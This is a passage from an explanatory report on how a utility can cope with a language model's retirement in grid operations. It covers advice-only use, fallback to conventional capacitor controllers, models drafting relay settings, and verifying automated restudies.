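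For capacitor switching, freezing the weights is probably better, provided that the utility keeps updating the system around the model. The utility can tighten the voltage check, filter the crew notes and restudy the model when the network changes. A new version becomes worthwhile when the engineers have had to exclude so many situations that the old one handles little by itself.

### Advice only, or conventional automation

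If no successor is ready on January 22, the utility has to withdraw the permission. It can still let an unstudied version give advice and have operators make the decisions. Reviewing 20 distinct decisions a day at three minutes each takes about an hour, spread over every shift.

CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills people need when it fails. The software could have the operator enter a decision before showing the model's proposal. This takes longer, but it keeps the operator in practice and shows each case where the operator and the model disagree.

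The utility should know how long the work takes without the model. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes a system that assists operators at CAISO, which runs most of California's grid. CAISO will judge the system first by whether it reduces the time operators spend reviewing outages, so CAISO is working out how long those reviews take now. A utility could use the same kind of figure to decide how many people it needs on shift if its model is retired.

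Conventional controllers can switch the capacitor banks instead. CISA recommends failsafes that return a process to traditional automation or manual control, with set thresholds for using them. It also says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. Capacitor switching may fall outside that warning if independent relays prevent dangerous voltages, but the controllers still have to work without the model.

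Controllers may not work if nobody has restudied their settings. Suppose a controller connects a 30 Mvar bank when the voltage falls below 138 kV and disconnects it above 142 kV. At the normal network strength of 1,500 MVA, the bank raises the voltage from 137.9 to 140.7 kV, and the controller leaves it connected. If the strength has fallen to 750 MVA, the bank raises the voltage to 143.4 kV, so the controller disconnects it, the voltage drops back to 137.9 kV, and the cycle repeats. Connecting below 134 kV and disconnecting above 143 kV would prevent this, because the bank would raise the voltage from 134 kV to only about 139.5 kV.

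The utility can find such problems by turning the model off for a day each month and letting the controllers run. The software should also switch to the controllers automatically when the vendor's server reports that a model no longer exists. Otherwise the banks would stay in their last positions until somebody noticed.

### Letting a model draft settings and logic

Retirement matters much less if the model drafts settings and never operates equipment. For the capacitor banks, it could propose thresholds for each season and each major line outage. An engineer would check them against a network study, and a technician would load them into the controllers. Those thresholds would stay in place after the vendor retired the model. The utility would lose some flexibility, because a controller with fixed thresholds can't respond to a new crew note about a sticking switch.

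*Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of this kind from ABB, which sells industrial control systems. A language model reads a plant's written requirements, such as a rule that acid may enter a reactor only while its level is between 20% and 90%. The model then selects blocks from a library of tested functions and connects them into a diagram. Ordinary code converts the diagram into a format that engineers can open, correct and test before they load it into a controller.

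The researchers tried the tool with GPT-5 on 65 sections of requirements for ten realistic but invented plants. It chose the right control strategy every time and made 98.6% of the main connections correctly. It got 5 of 173 alarm settings (2.9%) wrong, by inventing values or leaving some out. If each value in a relay settings file had the same chance of error, a 30-value file would be completely correct about 41% of the time.

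The claimed labour saving of 94% to 96% leaves out the time needed to check whether the logic works as intended. Koziolek and colleagues estimate that this review takes a median of 42.8 minutes per section, and that building a section by hand takes 86 to 128 minutes. With the review included, a section takes 128 to 171 minutes by hand and about 48 minutes with the tool, a saving of 63% to 72%. That is still large, but the times are estimates and the test did not simulate the plants. The researchers were also still developing the function that merges new logic with existing logic, which a utility would need for most modifications.

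A controller running a diagram that GPT-5 drafted will keep working after OpenAI shuts GPT-5 down. But ABB will have to test another model for future drafts, and if that model is worse, the engineers will have more to correct.

McGuinness, of the Electric Power Research Institute's European arm, tested four commercial language models on relay settings, giving them grid models, simulation results and written rules for choosing the settings. The tests date from 2024, so the kinds of mistakes are more informative now than the scores. Two models failed to identify that a line ran parallel to another and needed different settings. Another used a relay's delayed trip output where the scheme needed its immediate detection signal. With the delay in McGuinness's rules, a scheme meant to act at once would have acted 0.3 seconds late.

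McGuinness also reports that one model inverted a ratio when converting a line's impedance to the value the relay measures. On a 138 kV line, typical measuring transformers divide the current by 160 and the voltage by 1,200, so the relay measures an impedance of 40 ohms as 40 × 160 / 1,200, or 5.3 ohms. Inverting the ratio gives 300 ohms, and a relay with that setting could trip on ordinary load. But under the usual definition of the ratios, the formula that McGuinness calls wrong is correct. He may define the ratios differently, or the article may contain an error. A reviewer can check which formula is right by calculating the voltage and current at the relay.

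A convincing explanation can conceal errors like these. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* warns that a person skimming the text or a language model judging it will miss them, and that they show up only when someone recalculates the solution for the actual network. The model's draft should therefore go through the same fault study as an engineer's draft, with the same cases and an independent source for the line data.

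Ordinary review also misses mistakes in settings that people write. ReliabilityFirst's *2026 RF Protection Workshop Presentations* (2026) list incorrect settings as the most common cause of misoperations, and one that has been rising since 2023. In the earlier example, reviewers caught 80 of 90 known errors in 1,000 settings. If a model's drafts contained 180 errors and reviewers caught the same share, they would miss 20 instead of 10. The utility should count the errors in people's drafts and in the model's before it gives the model more of the work. McGuinness suggests running a model in parallel with the existing process, which would provide that comparison.

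Drafting does not always require a language model. *Expert systems for automated relay setting and coordination in transmission lines* (2026), a paper from Colombia, describes programs that calculate settings from rules written by engineers. Engineers checked the settings in simulations and put them into service on operating lines. A rule-based program is easier to inspect and has no weights for a vendor to retire, though somebody has to maintain the rules. Siemens' *Gridscale X Advanced Protection Assessment* (2026), a data sheet for a relay-setting tool, still calls it "virtually impossible" to create ideal settings without human intervention. This admission is persuasive because Siemens sells the tool and would benefit from claiming otherwise.

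### Automating the restudy

Automation can shorten the 150-day study only by replacing some of the live decisions. If engineers accept 2,000 simulated situations in their place, the remaining 1,000 live decisions take 50 days. A study that began on November 23, when Anthropic gave notice, would then end on January 12, ten days before Opus 4.5 retires. The simulated situations have to be as varied as real ones, or the shorter study will miss failures that the longer one would have found.

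Language models can help prepare and run the simulations. *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (2026) connects the models to PSS/E, a widely used program for network calculations. "Skill files" list the inputs, the order of calculations, the checks, and what to do when a step fails. Engineers can review these files like any other procedure and keep them when they change models. *PowerChain to PowerDAG* (2026) adds software that blocks invalid tool calls before they run, and reports that this improved reliability.

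These checks can pass even when the study uses the wrong network. In *GridMind* (2025), the software confirms that a power-flow calculation has reached a solution and that power balances at every point to within 0.0001 per unit, or 0.01 MVA on the usual 100 MVA base. If the AI model left in a line that is out for maintenance, the calculation could pass both tests and still give the wrong voltage. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) finds that most earlier systems rely on the solver's result without a separate verification step. This verification step should compare the network in the study with the utility's outage records.

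A search for the worst case is harder to verify. *Efficient Extreme Operating Condition Search for Online Relay Setting Calculation* (2025) uses a neural network to find the operating condition that brings a relay closest to a wrong trip. An instantaneous overcurrent relay, for example, should not trip for faults beyond the far end of its line, so engineers set it 20% to 30% above the largest current that a fault at the far end could cause. If that current is 4,000 A, a 25% margin gives a setting of 5,000 A. A conventional program can quickly confirm that the condition the network found produces 4,000 A. But that check would not reveal whether the search missed another condition that produces 5,200 A, in which case the relay could trip for a fault on the next line.

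The checking program therefore needs its own test. Engineers can give it 300 finished studies, each with one deliberate error, such as a missing line or an inverted ratio. If the program finds all 300 errors, the engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 errors of those kinds. The test does not show how well the program finds other kinds of error.

Railway engineers face the same problem with signalling data. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) proposes that a language model suggest a change, a formal solver test it against written rules, and an engineer confirm it. A log would record each proposal with the solver's result. The solver applies the rules even when they are wrong, so people still have to review them.

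A hosted language model is a poor checker because it has a retirement date too. If the vendor replaced it halfway through a study, the utility could not compare the scores from before and after. Engineers can instead use the model to help write a fixed checking program, review and test that program once, and then use it to grade every later version.
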